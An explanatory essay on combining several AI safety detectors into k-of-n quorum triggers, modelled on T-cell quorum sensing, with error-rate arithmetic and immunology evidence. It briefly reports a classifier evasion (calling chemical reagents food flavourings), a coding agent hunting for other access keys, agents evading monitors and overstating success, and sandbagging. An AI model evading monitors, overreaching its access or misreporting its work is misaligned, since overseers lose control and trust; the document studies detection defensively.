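# Immune quorums as a model for AI safety triggers that need several detectors to agree

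## What are an AI safety trigger and a quorum?

An AI safety trigger is a rule that turns warnings about an AI system into a response, such as refusing a request, pausing a task or shutting the system down. The warnings come from detectors, which read the system's inputs, outputs, internal activity or records and report whether they find danger. A detector can be a small piece of software, a second AI model or a person. All detectors make mistakes, and one way to reduce the effect of those mistakes is to require a quorum. A trigger with a quorum of k of n responds only when at least k of its n detectors signal danger.

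The immune system may use such a rule. Some immune responses seem to start only when enough T cells (a type of white blood cell) react together. This requirement may let the body keep T cells that react to its own tissue without attacking itself.

### One request, three detectors

Suppose a user asks a coding agent, an AI model that can run commands on a computer, to find out whether an attacker could break into a company's login page. The user may work for the company's security team or be planning a theft. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) study cybersecurity in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* partly because harmful requests in this field look so much like ordinary defensive work.

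The request first goes through a text classifier, a model trained to sort text into harmful and harmless. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one that guards Anthropic's Claude models against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It scores the user's prompt and then the answer as Claude writes it, always together with what came before. Anthropic's older system had one classifier for prompts and another for answers. Attackers got past it by, for example, having the model refer to chemical reagents as food flavourings, which looks harmless when the answer is read alone. Per attempt, testers found serious vulnerabilities in the newer system less than half as often as in the older one.

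While the model works on the request it also produces activations, long lists of numbers that it computes for every token (a word or piece of a word). An activation probe is a small model that developers train to recognise danger in those numbers. The simplest sort, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds everything up and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

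p = σ(w·x + b)

Here x stands for the activations, w for the weights, b for a constant and σ for the squeezing function. The probe signals when p rises above a threshold that its developers choose. Since the model computes its activations anyway, a probe adds very little computation. For one openly available model, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

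The third detector runs when the agent starts to act. Suppose the agent hits a login error and begins searching the computer for other access keys. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives this example, adapted from the company's incident log, and describes a tool-use monitor meant to block it. The monitor checks risky commands before they run. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's prose, so a plausible excuse from the agent cannot affect the result.

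The trigger determines what happens after a signal. In Anthropic's coding agent, a signal blocks a single command, and the agent can look for another way to do the job. Three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, stop the agent and bring in the user. Unlike a quorum, which counts different detectors, this rule counts one detector's signals over time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that reads the whole run of a long task and can pause it. The user then reviews what happened and lets the work continue if the alarm was false. Developers already run several kinds of detector on the same system. For example, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes layers that start with activation probes, followed by a model-based reviewer and then a human response.

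### Why most alarms are false

Two numbers describe how well a detector or a trigger works. The true positive rate is the share of dangerous cases in which it fires, so a detector that misses 17 dangerous cases in 100 has a true positive rate of 83%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases in which it fires.

Developers can usually move a detector's threshold to reduce false alarms, but it will then miss more attacks, and the reverse is also true. Kramár and colleagues chose their threshold by counting a false alarm on everyday traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack, because attacks are very rare. Their selected probe then fired on 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and missed 8.6% of short attack prompts. When they counted false alarms as fifty times as bad, the same design of probe fired on only 0.2% of the ordinary prompts but missed 16.7% of the attacks. A detector's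 true positive rate also depends on the kind of attack. Under the first weighting, the probe missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories.

Anthropic's tool monitor shows the same trade-off. It blocks a command only when two checks both flag it, so it is a small quorum of two out of two, although the same model runs both checks on the same input. The fast first check flags 8.5% of real commands from the company's staff. The slower second check re-examines those commands, and only 0.4% of all commands end up blocked. But on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, adding the second check raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%.

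An estimate from 52 cases is only rough. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a larger test, in which 1,053 paid testers each had to approve or reject one plainly dangerous command. The monitor blocked 89% of those commands, while the testers, who also count as detectors here, caught 13.6%.

How many alarms are real depends on a third number, the base rate, which is the share of all cases that are dangerous. Take a base rate of 1 in 10,000 and a detector with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%. Out of a million cases, 100 are dangerous, and the detector fires on 80 of them. The other 999,900 are harmless, and it fires on 5% of those, which is 49,995. So 80 alarms out of 50,075 are real, or about 0.16%. In general, with base rate r, true positive rate t and false positive rate f:

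share of alarms that are real = rt / (rt + (1 − r)f)

| Base rate | True positive rate | False positive rate | Share of alarms that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10,000 | 80% | 5% | 0.16% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100% | 5% | 0.20% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 80% | 0.4% | 2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 80% | 0.008% | 50% |
| 1 in 50 | 80% | 5% | 25% |

Catching every dangerous case barely raises the share of alarms that are real, as the second row shows. When danger is rare, nearly all the improvement has to come from lowering the false positive rate, which must fall by a factor of 625 before half the alarms are real.

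The figures in the example are realistic. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) had AI models read the logs of other AI models at work. At a false positive rate of 5%, the best of them caught around 80% of sandbagging, which is when a model hides what it can do. For the base rate, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 1 in 10,000 messages to ChatGPT shows possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI compares detecting these messages to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

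Base rates vary widely with the danger and with what counts as a case. The same OpenAI estimate is 0.07% when counting users in a week instead of messages. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe cases of evading monitors in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions, and severe cases of overstating success in about 2%. At a 2% base rate, the detector in the example does tolerably, with a quarter of its alarms being real, as shown in the last row of the table.

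Even much better detectors can produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Cunningham and colleagues' full system, which adds a probe's score to a classifier's, flagged only 0.05% of exchanges in a month-long trial on real traffic. If one exchange in 10,000 were an attack and the system caught every attack, four out of five flags would still be false alarms.

False alarms interrupt people and also lead them to stop paying attention to alarms. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of the permission requests they get. In the company's experiment, testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after fifty or more requests.

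### How bacteria sense a quorum

Biologists first described quorum sensing in bacteria. *Quorum Sensing by Monocyte-Derived Populations* (Postat and Bousso, 2019) traces it to work done more than fifty years ago on *Vibrio fischeri*, a luminous marine bacterium. Each cell makes a small signal molecule, called an autoinducer, which passes through its membrane into the surroundings. A few cells make too little to have any effect, but the molecule builds up as the cells multiply, so its concentration reflects how densely they are packed. Above a certain concentration, it binds to proteins that control genes, and all the cells in the area change their gene activity together. In *V. fischeri*, this turns on the genes for making light. Other species use the same mechanism to form biofilms, swarm, or make substances that harm a host, none of which would help a lone cell much.

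Postat and Bousso call something a quorum only if the molecule involved has no effect below the threshold. If the molecule already does something when very few cells are making it, they class it as ordinary signalling between neighbouring cells.

Some immune cells respond to their own density in much the same way. When the parasite *Leishmania major* infects the skin of a mouse, cells that can kill it gather there and release nitric oxide. Above about 5,000 of these cells per cubic millimetre, the nitric oxide is concentrated enough to slow their metabolism, and they release less of the signals that attract more cells. A quorum can therefore reduce a response as well as start one.

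In both cases the cells measure only how many of them there are. A *V. fischeri* cell releases its signalling molecule whether or not there is anything nearby to react to. A T cell or an AI detector joins the count only after it has classified something as dangerous, and it may be wrong. Enough wrong judgements will therefore produce a quorum of T cells or detectors just as right ones would.

### T cells, tolerance and the proposal

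A T cell carries many copies of one receptor, which binds certain peptides (short protein fragments) that other cells display on their surface. These peptides can be foreign, meaning they come from an invader such as a virus, or self, meaning they come from the body's own proteins. The T cell becomes active when its receptor binds a peptide firmly enough. The body assembles these receptors largely at random, so some can recognize invaders it has never encountered, but others fit self peptides. A T cell that reacts to a self peptide is the immune system's version of a false positive.

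Immune tolerance is the immune system's lack of response against the body's own tissue. Immunologists divide it into central and peripheral tolerance, according to where it happens. Central tolerance takes place in the thymus, the organ in the chest where T cells mature. Many of the T cells that bind strongly to peptides from the body's own proteins die there before they can enter the blood. Peripheral tolerance restrains those that escape into the rest of the body, and much of it depends on regulatory T cells, which suppress other T cells.

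One way they do this is by using up interleukin-2 (IL-2), a signalling protein that activated T cells release and need in order to multiply. *Immunoregulation via Cell Density and Quorum Sensing-like Mechanisms* (Naoun, Raphael and Forsthuber, 2022) explains that regulatory T cells cannot make IL-2, so they take it up from their surroundings and leave less for other T cells. Regulatory T cells depend heavily on IL-2, and mice without it develop a fatal autoimmune disease. The paper also compares IL-2 to a bacterial autoinducer, since its level can reflect how many active T cells are nearby. T cells may therefore be able to use it to sense a quorum.

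If the body does work like this, it can tolerate unreliable cells because no single cell's mistake is enough to start an attack. The proposal is for AI systems to tolerate imperfect detectors in the same way, by refusing or shutting down only when k of n detectors agree. Few studies have tried an immune-style quorum on AI detectors directly, so most of the evidence has to come from immunology, decision theory, reliability engineering and measurements of AI detectors' errors.

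The proposal requires each detector to be better than chance, meaning that it fires on a larger share of dangerous cases than of harmless ones. A detector that fires on 5% of both gives no information, and neither do a hundred independent copies of it. The proposal also requires the detectors to make their errors on mostly different cases. If two detectors each have a false positive rate of 5% and err independently, both fire on only 0.25% of harmless cases. If they err on the same cases, both fire on 5%, and requiring them to agree doesn't reduce false positives.

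## How does a quorum of T cells spare the body's own tissue?

Healthy people carry T cells that can react to their own tissue, yet these cells do not normally attack it. *Quorum sensing allows T cells to discriminate between self and nonself* (Butler, Kardar and Chakraborty, 2013) presents a mathematical model of how the body prevents such attacks while still responding to infections. In the model, individual T cells are unreliable, and whether an immune response follows depends on how many of them react together.

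### How self-reactive cells get through the thymus

The thymus has little time to test each T cell. *Towards a quantitative theory of tolerance* (Mora and Walczak, 2023) estimates that a mammal's roughly 20,000 genes could each yield about 300 peptides, and that the body displays between 1% and 5% of the resulting six million. A T cell therefore has to ignore between 60,000 and 300,000 self peptides, but it spends only four or five days in the thymus and meets about 500 of the cells that display them.

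It is hard to count how many different peptides a T cell meets in that time, so Butler and colleagues inferred the number indirectly. In their model, the more self peptides a T cell has met and survived, the smaller the share of all peptides it can recognise. Using other researchers' measurements of how many T cells in mice recognise a particular peptide, they estimated that each T cell meets about 7,000 self peptides, or 2–10% of the total.

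With so many cells and so many peptides, some mistakes are practically certain. Alex Levine of UCLA shows this in a commentary on the model. Let p be the probability that a T cell reacts to a random peptide, N the number of self peptides, x the share of them that the cell did not meet in the thymus, and T the number of different receptors in the body, which is about a million. Then:

chance that no T cell reacts to any self peptide = (1 − px)^(TN) ≈ e^(−pxTN)

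Using reasonable values, Levine estimates this chance at about 1 in 10,000. That corresponds to an average of about nine dangerous pairings of receptor and self peptide, since e^(−9.2) is roughly 1 in 10,000.

Tiffeau-Mayer, Levine and colleagues found in *How Different are Self and Nonself?* that self and foreign peptides follow nearly the same statistical pattern, so a T cell can't rely on a shared feature to avoid self peptides it has never encountered. The immune system can tell the two apart only because the body's own peptides are one particular sample from that pattern, with gaps between them that T cells can target.

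More recent work suggests the thymus does better than Butler and colleagues thought. Meyer, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Central T cell tolerance from sparse peptide sampling*, estimate that each T cell meets between 20,000 and 200,000 of about 426,000 self peptides. They also point out that a receptor fits many similar peptides, typically about a thousand of the 64 million possible ones. If a T cell meets any self peptide it fits, it dies or becomes a regulatory T cell. A receptor whose best match is a human self peptide also fits about 44 other self peptides on average. If the cell had an independent 10% chance of meeting each of those 45 peptides, its chance of missing them all would be 0.9^45, or under 1%.

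Meyer and colleagues' full model accounts for how common each peptide is. In this model, meeting 10% of self peptides is enough to avoid about 90% of the reactivity to the body's own tissue. Protection is best for common peptides, because those that are common elsewhere in the body tend to be common in the thymus too. Some self-reactive cells still escape, so the body needs another way to restrain them.

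### How a large group gets past regulatory T cells

Butler and colleagues' answer depends on active T cells and regulatory T cells competing for IL-2. Yin, Melton and colleagues (2023), in *How persistent infection overcomes peripheral tolerance mechanisms*, explain how the number of active T cells determines the outcome. If only a few are active in a tissue, the regulatory T cells can consume nearly all of their IL-2, and the active cells cannot multiply and mature. If many are active in the same place, they release more IL-2 than the regulatory T cells can consume, and they share what is left.

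A simple calculation shows where the quorum comes from. Suppose that each active cell releases q molecules of IL-2 an hour and that the regulatory T cells nearby can take up at most U molecules an hour. With n active cells, the amount left over is:

IL-2 left over per hour = nq − U

This is above zero only if n is greater than U/q. Adding regulatory T cells raises U and therefore the quorum.

Regulatory T cells win the competition when IL-2 is scarce because they can take it up at lower concentrations. Wietfeld, Ganzinger and colleagues (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Regulatory T Cell Localization*, simulated this with values drawn partly from experiments. Their strongest regulatory T cells take up IL-2 at half their maximum rate when its concentration is only 3 picomolar, while responding T cells need 20 picomolar. The T cells' internal response to IL-2 also rises steeply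 with its concentration c, here in picomolar:

response = c³ / (10³ + c³)

The response is 11% of its maximum at 5 picomolar IL-2 and 89% at 20 picomolar, so a fourfold increase in IL-2 can turn a weak response into a nearly full one.

Yin (2025), in *Mechanistic insights into how collective effects mediate the T cell response*, modelled how the number of T cells and the amount of IL-2 change together. The model settles into either an effective or an ineffective immune response, separated by a threshold. Yin found such a threshold across randomised parameters, so its existence does not depend on finely tuned values. Its position depends on the concentration of IL-2 as well as the number of active cells, so the size of the quorum can vary. A smaller group might be enough where IL-2 is already plentiful.

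### How a quorum enlarges a small difference

A single T cell may be only slightly more likely to react to a foreign peptide than to a self peptide. Yin and colleagues illustrate how a quorum enlarges the difference with a deliberately artificial example. Suppose that a T cell has a probability of 0.5 of reacting to a foreign peptide and 0.4 of reacting to a self peptide, and that ten cells must all react. If they react independently, the probabilities of a response are:

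foreign peptide: 0.5^10 ≈ 0.098%

self peptide: 0.4^10 ≈ 0.010%

The ratio rises from 1.25 for one cell to 1.25^10, or about 9.3, but the chance of responding to the invader falls from 50% to about 0.1%. An immune system that worked like this would hardly ever attack its own tissue or fight an infection.

The remedy is to draw the quorum from a much larger pool of cells. If 1,000 independent cells have the same two probabilities, about 500 will react to the foreign peptide and about 400 to the self peptide, with little variation. If a response requires any 450 of them to react, the group responds to the foreign peptide more than 99.9% of the time and to the self peptide less than 0.1% of the time. Mora and Walczak compare this reasoning to Condorcet's jury theorem, which concerns majority votes. *Quantitative Immunology for Physicists* (2019) also notes that collective decisions set a lower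 limit on how diverse the body's T cells must be.

The body's pool of T cells is very large, but each cell has only a tiny chance of matching any given peptide. Butler and colleagues estimated that the best quorum is around 40 cells. According to Mora and Walczak's account of the model, 10 to 30 T cells recognise a typical self peptide and 50 to 100 recognise a typical foreign one.

These are averages, and the actual number will vary by chance. When many cells each have a small, independent chance of reacting, the number that react follows a Poisson distribution. If the average is λ, the chance of reaching a quorum of k is:

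P(at least k cells react) = 1 − Σ e^(−λ) λ^i / i!, summed over i from 0 to k − 1

For a quorum of 40, this gives:

| Peptide | Average number of reacting cells | Chance of reaching the quorum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self | 10 | less than 1 in a trillion |
| Self | 20 | 0.005% |
| Self | 30 | 4.6% |
| Foreign | 50 | 93.5% |
| Foreign | 75 | more than 99.999% |
| Foreign | 100 | almost 100% |

The quorum separates most self peptides from most foreign ones very well, but it does worse near the boundary. A self peptide that draws an average of 30 cells has a 4.6% chance of being attacked, which matters because the body displays so many self peptides. If 1,000 of them each drew that average, about 46 would reach the quorum. Raising the quorum to 50 cells would lower the chance for each to 0.05%, but the body would then respond to the weakest foreign peptides only about half the time.

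The separation also depends on how many self-reactive cells the thymus removes. MIT's lecture slides *Quorum sensing (Peripheral tolerance)* assume that a T cell meets about 70% of all self peptides. If the thymus removed 70% of the cells that match a self peptide, 50 to 100 cells would become 15 to 30, which is close to the range in the table. But if a T cell meets only 2–10% of self peptides, as another estimate suggests, and the thymus removed only that share of the matching cells, 45 to 98 would remain, and no quorum could distinguish those from the cells that match a foreign peptide. Meyer and colleagues' model could explain the gap even under the lower estimate, because in it meeting a few self peptides removes many of the cells that would react to others.

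### What the experiments measured

Several experiments since 2013 have found that T cells behave differently in larger groups. Of these, immunologists most often compare Polonsky's with Butler's estimate, because it produced a similar number.

In *Induction of CD4 T cell memory by local cellular collectivity* (2018), Polonsky, Rimer and colleagues studied CD4 T cells, which mostly help other immune cells. They placed mouse cells in wells 80 micrometres across, with about five cells per well on average, and activated them with antibody-coated beads. Over four days they filmed the wells and tracked a protein that marks cells on the way to becoming memory cells, which persist and respond to later infections. By the end, most cells carried the marker in wells that began with more than seven cells, compared with only a small fraction in wells that began with one or two. Neighbouring wells shared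 fluid but could still differ, so the effect was local.

The starting number mattered mainly because larger groups grew to a given size sooner. What best predicted the share of memory-like cells was the number in the well at that moment, N, which the team described with a logistic curve:

share of memory-like cells = M / (1 + e^(−r(N − N_c)))

M is the maximum share, r the steepness of the curve and N_c the critical number, which came to about 30.

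That is close to 40, and the MIT slides list the experiment as a validation of Butler's model, but it tested something different. The beads activated every T cell in the same artificial way, so the experiment could not show whether a quorum separates self peptides from foreign ones. Its outcome was also the formation of memory cells, while in Butler's model the quorum determines whether cells multiply. The average rate at which cells multiplied did not depend on the starting number. However, Polonsky and colleagues added no regulatory T cells, so nothing was competing for IL-2 in the way the model requires.

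IL-2 also had a different role from the one in Butler's model. Blocking it lowered M, the maximum share of memory-like cells, though the team could not rule out that it also affected the critical number. Blocking IL-6, another signalling protein, raised the critical number.

*Quorum Regulation via Nested Antagonistic Feedback Circuits* (Zenke, Palm and colleagues, 2020) is a study of CD8 T cells, which kill infected cells. After activation, these cells form clusters and stimulate their neighbours through two surface proteins, CD80 and CD86. Mouse T cells that lacked both proteins failed to multiply on their own, but did about as well as normal cells when the two were mixed. They also benefited when a barrier let only dissolved molecules pass between the two groups. Adding IL-2 or genes that prevent cell death restored their growth, but adding a gene that promotes cell division did not. So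 neighbours helped mainly by keeping the cells alive.

As the same cells become more crowded, IL-2 also leads them to make more of a receptor called CTLA-4, which limits further growth. The study examined how this makes the size of the population more predictable. The experiment supports the idea that T cells share IL-2, but, like Polonsky's, it did not compare self with foreign peptides.

Wong and colleagues (2021) studied something closer to the competition in Butler's model. According to Yin and colleagues' summary, they combined mouse experiments with computer models and prevented regulatory T cells from making part of the receptor that captures IL-2. Active T cells then received stronger IL-2 signals, and the IL-2 spread further to other active cells. The density of regulatory T cells affected the balance non-linearly. Butler's model predicts this if regulatory T cells set the size of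 the quorum.

*The case for absolute ligand discrimination* (2015) describes an older result that is harder to reconcile with a quorum. The peak concentration of IL-2 rose almost in proportion to the amount of antigen (the material that T cells recognise) and hardly depended on the number of T cells. Zenke and colleagues did find more IL-2 where T cells were denser, so the relationship may depend on the conditions. But if IL-2 mostly reflects the amount of antigen rather than how many cells agree, a group of T cells would be a poor model for a vote among detectors.

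In *Multicellular Control of T cell Responses*, Gai (2026) immunised mice with one of two foreign proteins and imaged their lymph nodes, where T cells meet antigens. One protein provides many different peptides and the other only a few. The first produced local hotspots of active T cells around the cells displaying its peptides, and T cells in these dense regions showed stronger signs of activation. This suggests that T cells recognising different peptides from one invader can contribute to the same quorum. However, the study compared two foreign proteins, and the mice may have started with more T cells able to recognise one than the other.

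A local quorum could still fail if IL-2 leaked from one group to another. Wietfeld and colleagues simulated a strong group of T cells next to a weak one and measured how much the strong group boosted its neighbour. Regulatory T cells that clustered around the sources of IL-2 reduced this boost in all 36 conditions tested, by a median of 34%, while weakening the strong group's own signal by only about 4%. When the groups were 100 micrometres apart, the clustered cells reduced the weak group's extra growth by 61.5% and the strong group's growth by 14.3%. Microscopy shows that regulatory T cells do cluster around cells that make IL-2, but these reductions come from a simulation.

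### When peptides start with different numbers of T cells

Mora and Walczak's main objection is that the quorum model must assume that roughly the same number of T cells match each peptide before the thymus removes any. The number actually varies by a factor of ten to a hundred, even among foreign peptides.

In one example, 200 T cells recognise a self peptide at first, and the thymus removes half of them, leaving 100. Another 100 cells recognise a foreign peptide, and the thymus removes none of these. The body cannot tell the two peptides apart by counting cells, so with a quorum of 40 it would attack both. It can also fail to attack a foreign peptide. If only 20 cells recognise one, the chance of a response is 0.005%, the same as for a self peptide with 20 matching cells.

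So the thymus cannot only remove a fixed share of self-reactive cells. Something has to control how many remain, or the quorum has to change with the peptide. Mora and Walczak propose that regulatory T cells, many of which recognise self peptides, help with this. In one model they describe, the more ordinary T cells a self peptide stimulates, the more regulatory T cells it stimulates too. A self peptide that activates 100 ordinary cells would then also activate more regulatory cells, which would consume more IL-2 and so raise the quorum for that peptide. Ordinary T cells would need to be numerous enough to overcome the regulatory cells that the peptide normally activates, instead of reaching the same total for every peptide.

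Mora and Walczak also suggest that T cells respond to changes in the amount of antigen. An antigen could stimulate T cells quickly and regulatory T cells more slowly, so that a sudden increase causes a response while a steady level does not. T cells that receive only weak signals, or signals without inflammation, can also enter a state called anergy, in which they lose much of their ability to multiply. Both processes would help the body tolerate its own peptides, which are always present.

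Neither proposal is complete. Cytomegalovirus can remain in the body for years without causing symptoms, yet a large and growing share of T cells responds to it. This is hard to explain if the immune system adapts to whatever stays constant. Regulatory T cells also make up only about 5–10% of CD4 T cells, and Mora and Walczak say it is unclear whether so few can provide all the restraint needed.

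Milo (2026), in *Spatial stochasticity in lymph node microdomains optimizes host protection and enforces self-tolerance*, found that regulatory T cells can also respond strongly to foreign antigens, often more strongly than ordinary T cells. Milo proposes that T cells and regulatory T cells compete in small local clusters whose make-up varies by chance, and that only the most strongly reacting T cells win. On this account, how strongly each cell reacts matters as well as how many react.

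*The role of IL-2 in type 2 immunity* describes how regulatory T cells absorb the small amounts of IL-2 that stray self-reactive cells release. But the body also needs some helper T cells that develop from weak stimulation and are especially sensitive to the supply of IL-2. A simple threshold on IL-2 would seem to suppress them along with the self-reactive cells.

### Other explanations of tolerance

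Regulatory T cells might distinguish self from foreign antigens without a quorum of ordinary T cells. *Robust and Accurate Discrimination of Self/Non-Self Antigen Presentations* (2016) presents a model in which regulatory T cells gather on the cells that display antigens and suppress the ordinary T cells there. In this model, the number of regulatory T cells on a displaying cell determines whether the ordinary ones can multiply, even when ordinary T cells bind self and foreign antigens with overlapping strengths. This model and Butler's can both explain why removing regulatory T cells leads to autoimmunity, so that observation does not favour either.

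*An integrated view of immunological tolerance* (Bretscher, 2022) defends a quorum hypothesis that goes back to a 1970 proposal. Under this hypothesis, an antigen activates T cells only if enough cells that recognise it are present together, and a T cell that meets its antigen alone becomes inactive. T cells that recognise self antigens leave the thymus one or a few at a time. Because those antigens are in the body from early in life, they inactivate the T cells before enough of the cells have built up to cooperate. T cells that recognise a foreign antigen build up while it is absent, so enough are ready to cooperate when it arrives.

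Bretscher's hypothesis differs from Butler's model in its use of time. In Butler's model, regulatory T cells hold back a small group of T cells because the group produces too little IL-2, whereas Bretscher proposes that the antigen permanently switches off any T cell that meets it alone. Switching a cell off must take at least a day or so, or cells would become inactive before others could join them.

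In two better-known theories, T cells need evidence of a threat in addition to the antigen. In 1989, Charles Janeway noted that many purified proteins provoke no immune response unless researchers add material from microbes. He proposed that cells displaying an antigen must detect microbial molecules before they can activate CD4 T cells. Five years later, Polly Matzinger pointed out that the body rejects foreign grafts even when they contain no such molecules. In her danger model, the extra signal comes from dangerous circumstances. According to Bretscher, most immunologists believe that T cells need one of these signals.

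For an AI trigger, Bretscher's hypothesis corresponds to requiring more detectors to agree about one request. Janeway's and Matzinger's models correspond to requiring a separate kind of evidence that something is wrong.

Bretscher's main argument against those two models is that danger signals are not specific to one antigen. The body is always responding to some infection. If a signal from an infection could activate any T cell nearby, it would also activate self-reactive cells that had just left the thymus. A quorum avoids this only if it consists of T cells reacting to the same thing. In support, Bretscher cites experiments from his own laboratory with two unrelated antigens. T cells that recognised one antigen helped to activate T cells that recognised the other only when the antigens were joined.

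Other evidence comes from grafts that Colin Anderson and colleagues placed inside mice before their immune systems were working. The mice rejected grafts that differed from their own tissue in several minor ways, but tolerated grafts with a single minor difference. A quorum explains this well, because a graft with more differences attracts more T cells. But the graft's location also mattered. Female mice rejected male skin grafts but tolerated male grafts inside the body, although both carried the same male antigen. Bretscher suggests that skin may favour immunity because it is a barrier against invaders and has many general defences. His explanation relies on local conditions of the kind that Janeway and Matzinger emphasise, so the number of T cells does not seem to be enough to determine the response.

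Bretscher also argues that a large quorum slows the response, because enough T cells take longer to gather while an infection spreads. A gene called AIRE may reduce this delay by causing the thymus to display peptides that otherwise occur mainly elsewhere in the body. More self-reactive cells then die before leaving the thymus, so the body can manage with a smaller quorum and respond faster. Mice without AIRE develop autoimmune disease, which Bretscher attributes to too many self-reactive cells arriving at once and reaching the quorum. A simpler explanation fits equally well, since removing fewer self-reactive cells would be harmful with or without a quorum.

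## When do several weak detectors do better than one?

In Butler's model, the quorum comes from a very large pool of T cells. An AI developer may have five detectors, though each can be far more reliable than a T cell. With so few detectors, raising or lowering the quorum by one can determine whether the group does better or worse than a single detector.

All the calculations below assume that detectors err independently. This means that among dangerous cases, knowing whether one detector fired doesn't help predict whether another did, and the same is true among harmless cases. Across all cases, the detectors will still tend to agree, because every useful detector fires more often when there is danger. Real detectors often violate the independence assumption, so the results are closer to a best case than to a forecast.

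### Choosing a quorum for five detectors

Suppose that each of n detectors fires with probability p. The chance that one particular set of i detectors fires while the rest stay silent is p^i (1 − p)^(n − i), and there are C(n, i) = n! / (i! (n − i)!) such sets. A trigger with a quorum of k fires whenever i is at least k, so:

P(trigger fires) = Σ C(n, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n − i), summed over i from k to n

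Setting p to the detectors' true positive rate gives the trigger's true positive rate, and setting it to their false positive rate gives the trigger's false positive rate.

Take five detectors like the one in the earlier base-rate example, each with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%. For a quorum of three, the false positive rate is:

10 × 0.05^3 × 0.95^2 + 5 × 0.05^4 × 0.95 + 0.05^5 ≈ 0.12%

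The table gives the results for every quorum. The last column assumes that 1 case in 10,000 is dangerous.

| Trigger | True positive rate | False positive rate | Share of alarms that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One detector alone | 80% | 5% | 0.16% |
| One of five | 99.97% | 22.6% | 0.04% |
| Two of five | 99.3% | 2.3% | 0.44% |
| Three of five | 94.2% | 0.12% | 7.5% |
| Four of five | 73.7% | 0.003% | 71% |
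| Five of five | 32.8% | 0.00003% | 99% |

A quorum of two or three improves both rates at once, which changing a single detector's threshold cannot do. On average, a dangerous case sets off four of the five detectors and a harmless case sets off 0.25, so a quorum of three falls well between the two averages. In the earlier example of a million cases, a quorum of three would catch about 94 of the 100 dangerous cases and give about 1,160 false alarms, while a single detector would catch 80 and give almost 50,000 false alarms.

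Requiring all five detectors to agree misses two thirds of the dangerous cases, much as a quorum of ten out of ten T cells missed nearly every invader. A larger pool helps here too, since a quorum of five out of ten detectors would catch 99.4% of dangerous cases with a false positive rate of 0.006%.

*Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) shows the same trade-off with real AI classifiers that identify members of the public in recordings of city council meetings. Among the combinations tested, requiring two classifiers to agree gave the highest precision (the share of positive labels that are correct), at 93.0%. Accepting a positive label from either of two classifiers gave the highest true positive rate, at 85.4%. A majority of three gave the best balance between the two measures.

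### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the best-known result about groups of this kind in 1785. His theorem concerns a majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. If every voter has the same probability of being right, that probability is above one half, and the voters are right or wrong independently, then the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100% as the group grows (through odd numbers, to avoid ties).

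The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* compares the voters to repeated tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. With more tosses, the share of correct ones gets closer to the coin's bias, so if the bias is above one half, a majority of many tosses will almost certainly be correct. When each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of five is right 68% of the time, a majority of 25 about 85% and a majority of 101 about 98%. If each voter is right less than half the time, larger groups do worse.

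*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) uses Condorcet's theorem to argue that enough detectors combined will detect hidden tampering in AI models with a probability approaching one. This is too optimistic unless the detectors' errors are independent. The three classifiers in the council study were each right between 84.7% and 86.7% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time, but it was right only 87.7% of the time because all three used the same underlying model.

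The theorem also describes each voter only by its probability of being right, which is almost no guide to whether a detector catches rare dangers. If 1 case in 10,000 is dangerous, a detector that never fires is right 99.99% of the time.

### Where the quorum has to lie

Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues (2019), in *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems*, correct this by treating the two kinds of error separately. As a group grows, the share of its members that fire settles near the true positive rate in dangerous cases and near the false positive rate in harmless ones. To tell the two apart, the required share of votes has to lie between them:

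false positive rate < required share of votes < true positive rate

A simple majority meets this condition only if the true positive rate is above 50% and the false positive rate is below 50%. A version of Condorcet's theorem described in the Stanford Encyclopedia likewise requires jurors to be more likely right than wrong both when the defendant is guilty and when the defendant is innocent. This is a stricter requirement than being right more than half the time overall.

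Suppose a developer has set five detectors so strictly that each fires on 30% of dangerous cases and 1% of harmless ones. The developer could also build 21 such detectors.

| Trigger | True positive rate | False positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One detector alone | 30% | 1% |
| Three of five (a majority) | 16.3% | 0.001% |
| Two of five | 47.2% | 0.1% |
| 11 of 21 (a majority) | 2.6% | practically zero |
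| Four of 21 | 91.4% | 0.005% |

Under majority voting, adding detectors makes the trigger miss more dangerous cases, because these cases set off about 30% of the detectors, however many there are, and a majority requires over 50%. A quorum of four out of 21 requires only 19%, so it catches most dangerous cases and still has very few false alarms.

A developer who looked only at accuracy could miss the failure. With a base rate of 1 in 10,000, one of these detectors is right in 99.0% of cases, and a majority vote raises this towards 99.99% because it hardly ever fires.

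The condition guarantees an improvement only for large groups. With five detectors, a required share of 15% is between 1% and 30%, but it rounds up to one detector, which raises the false positive rate from 1% to 4.9%. A share of 25% rounds up to two detectors, which improves both rates. For a small group, it is safer to calculate both rates with the binomial formula than to rely on the condition.

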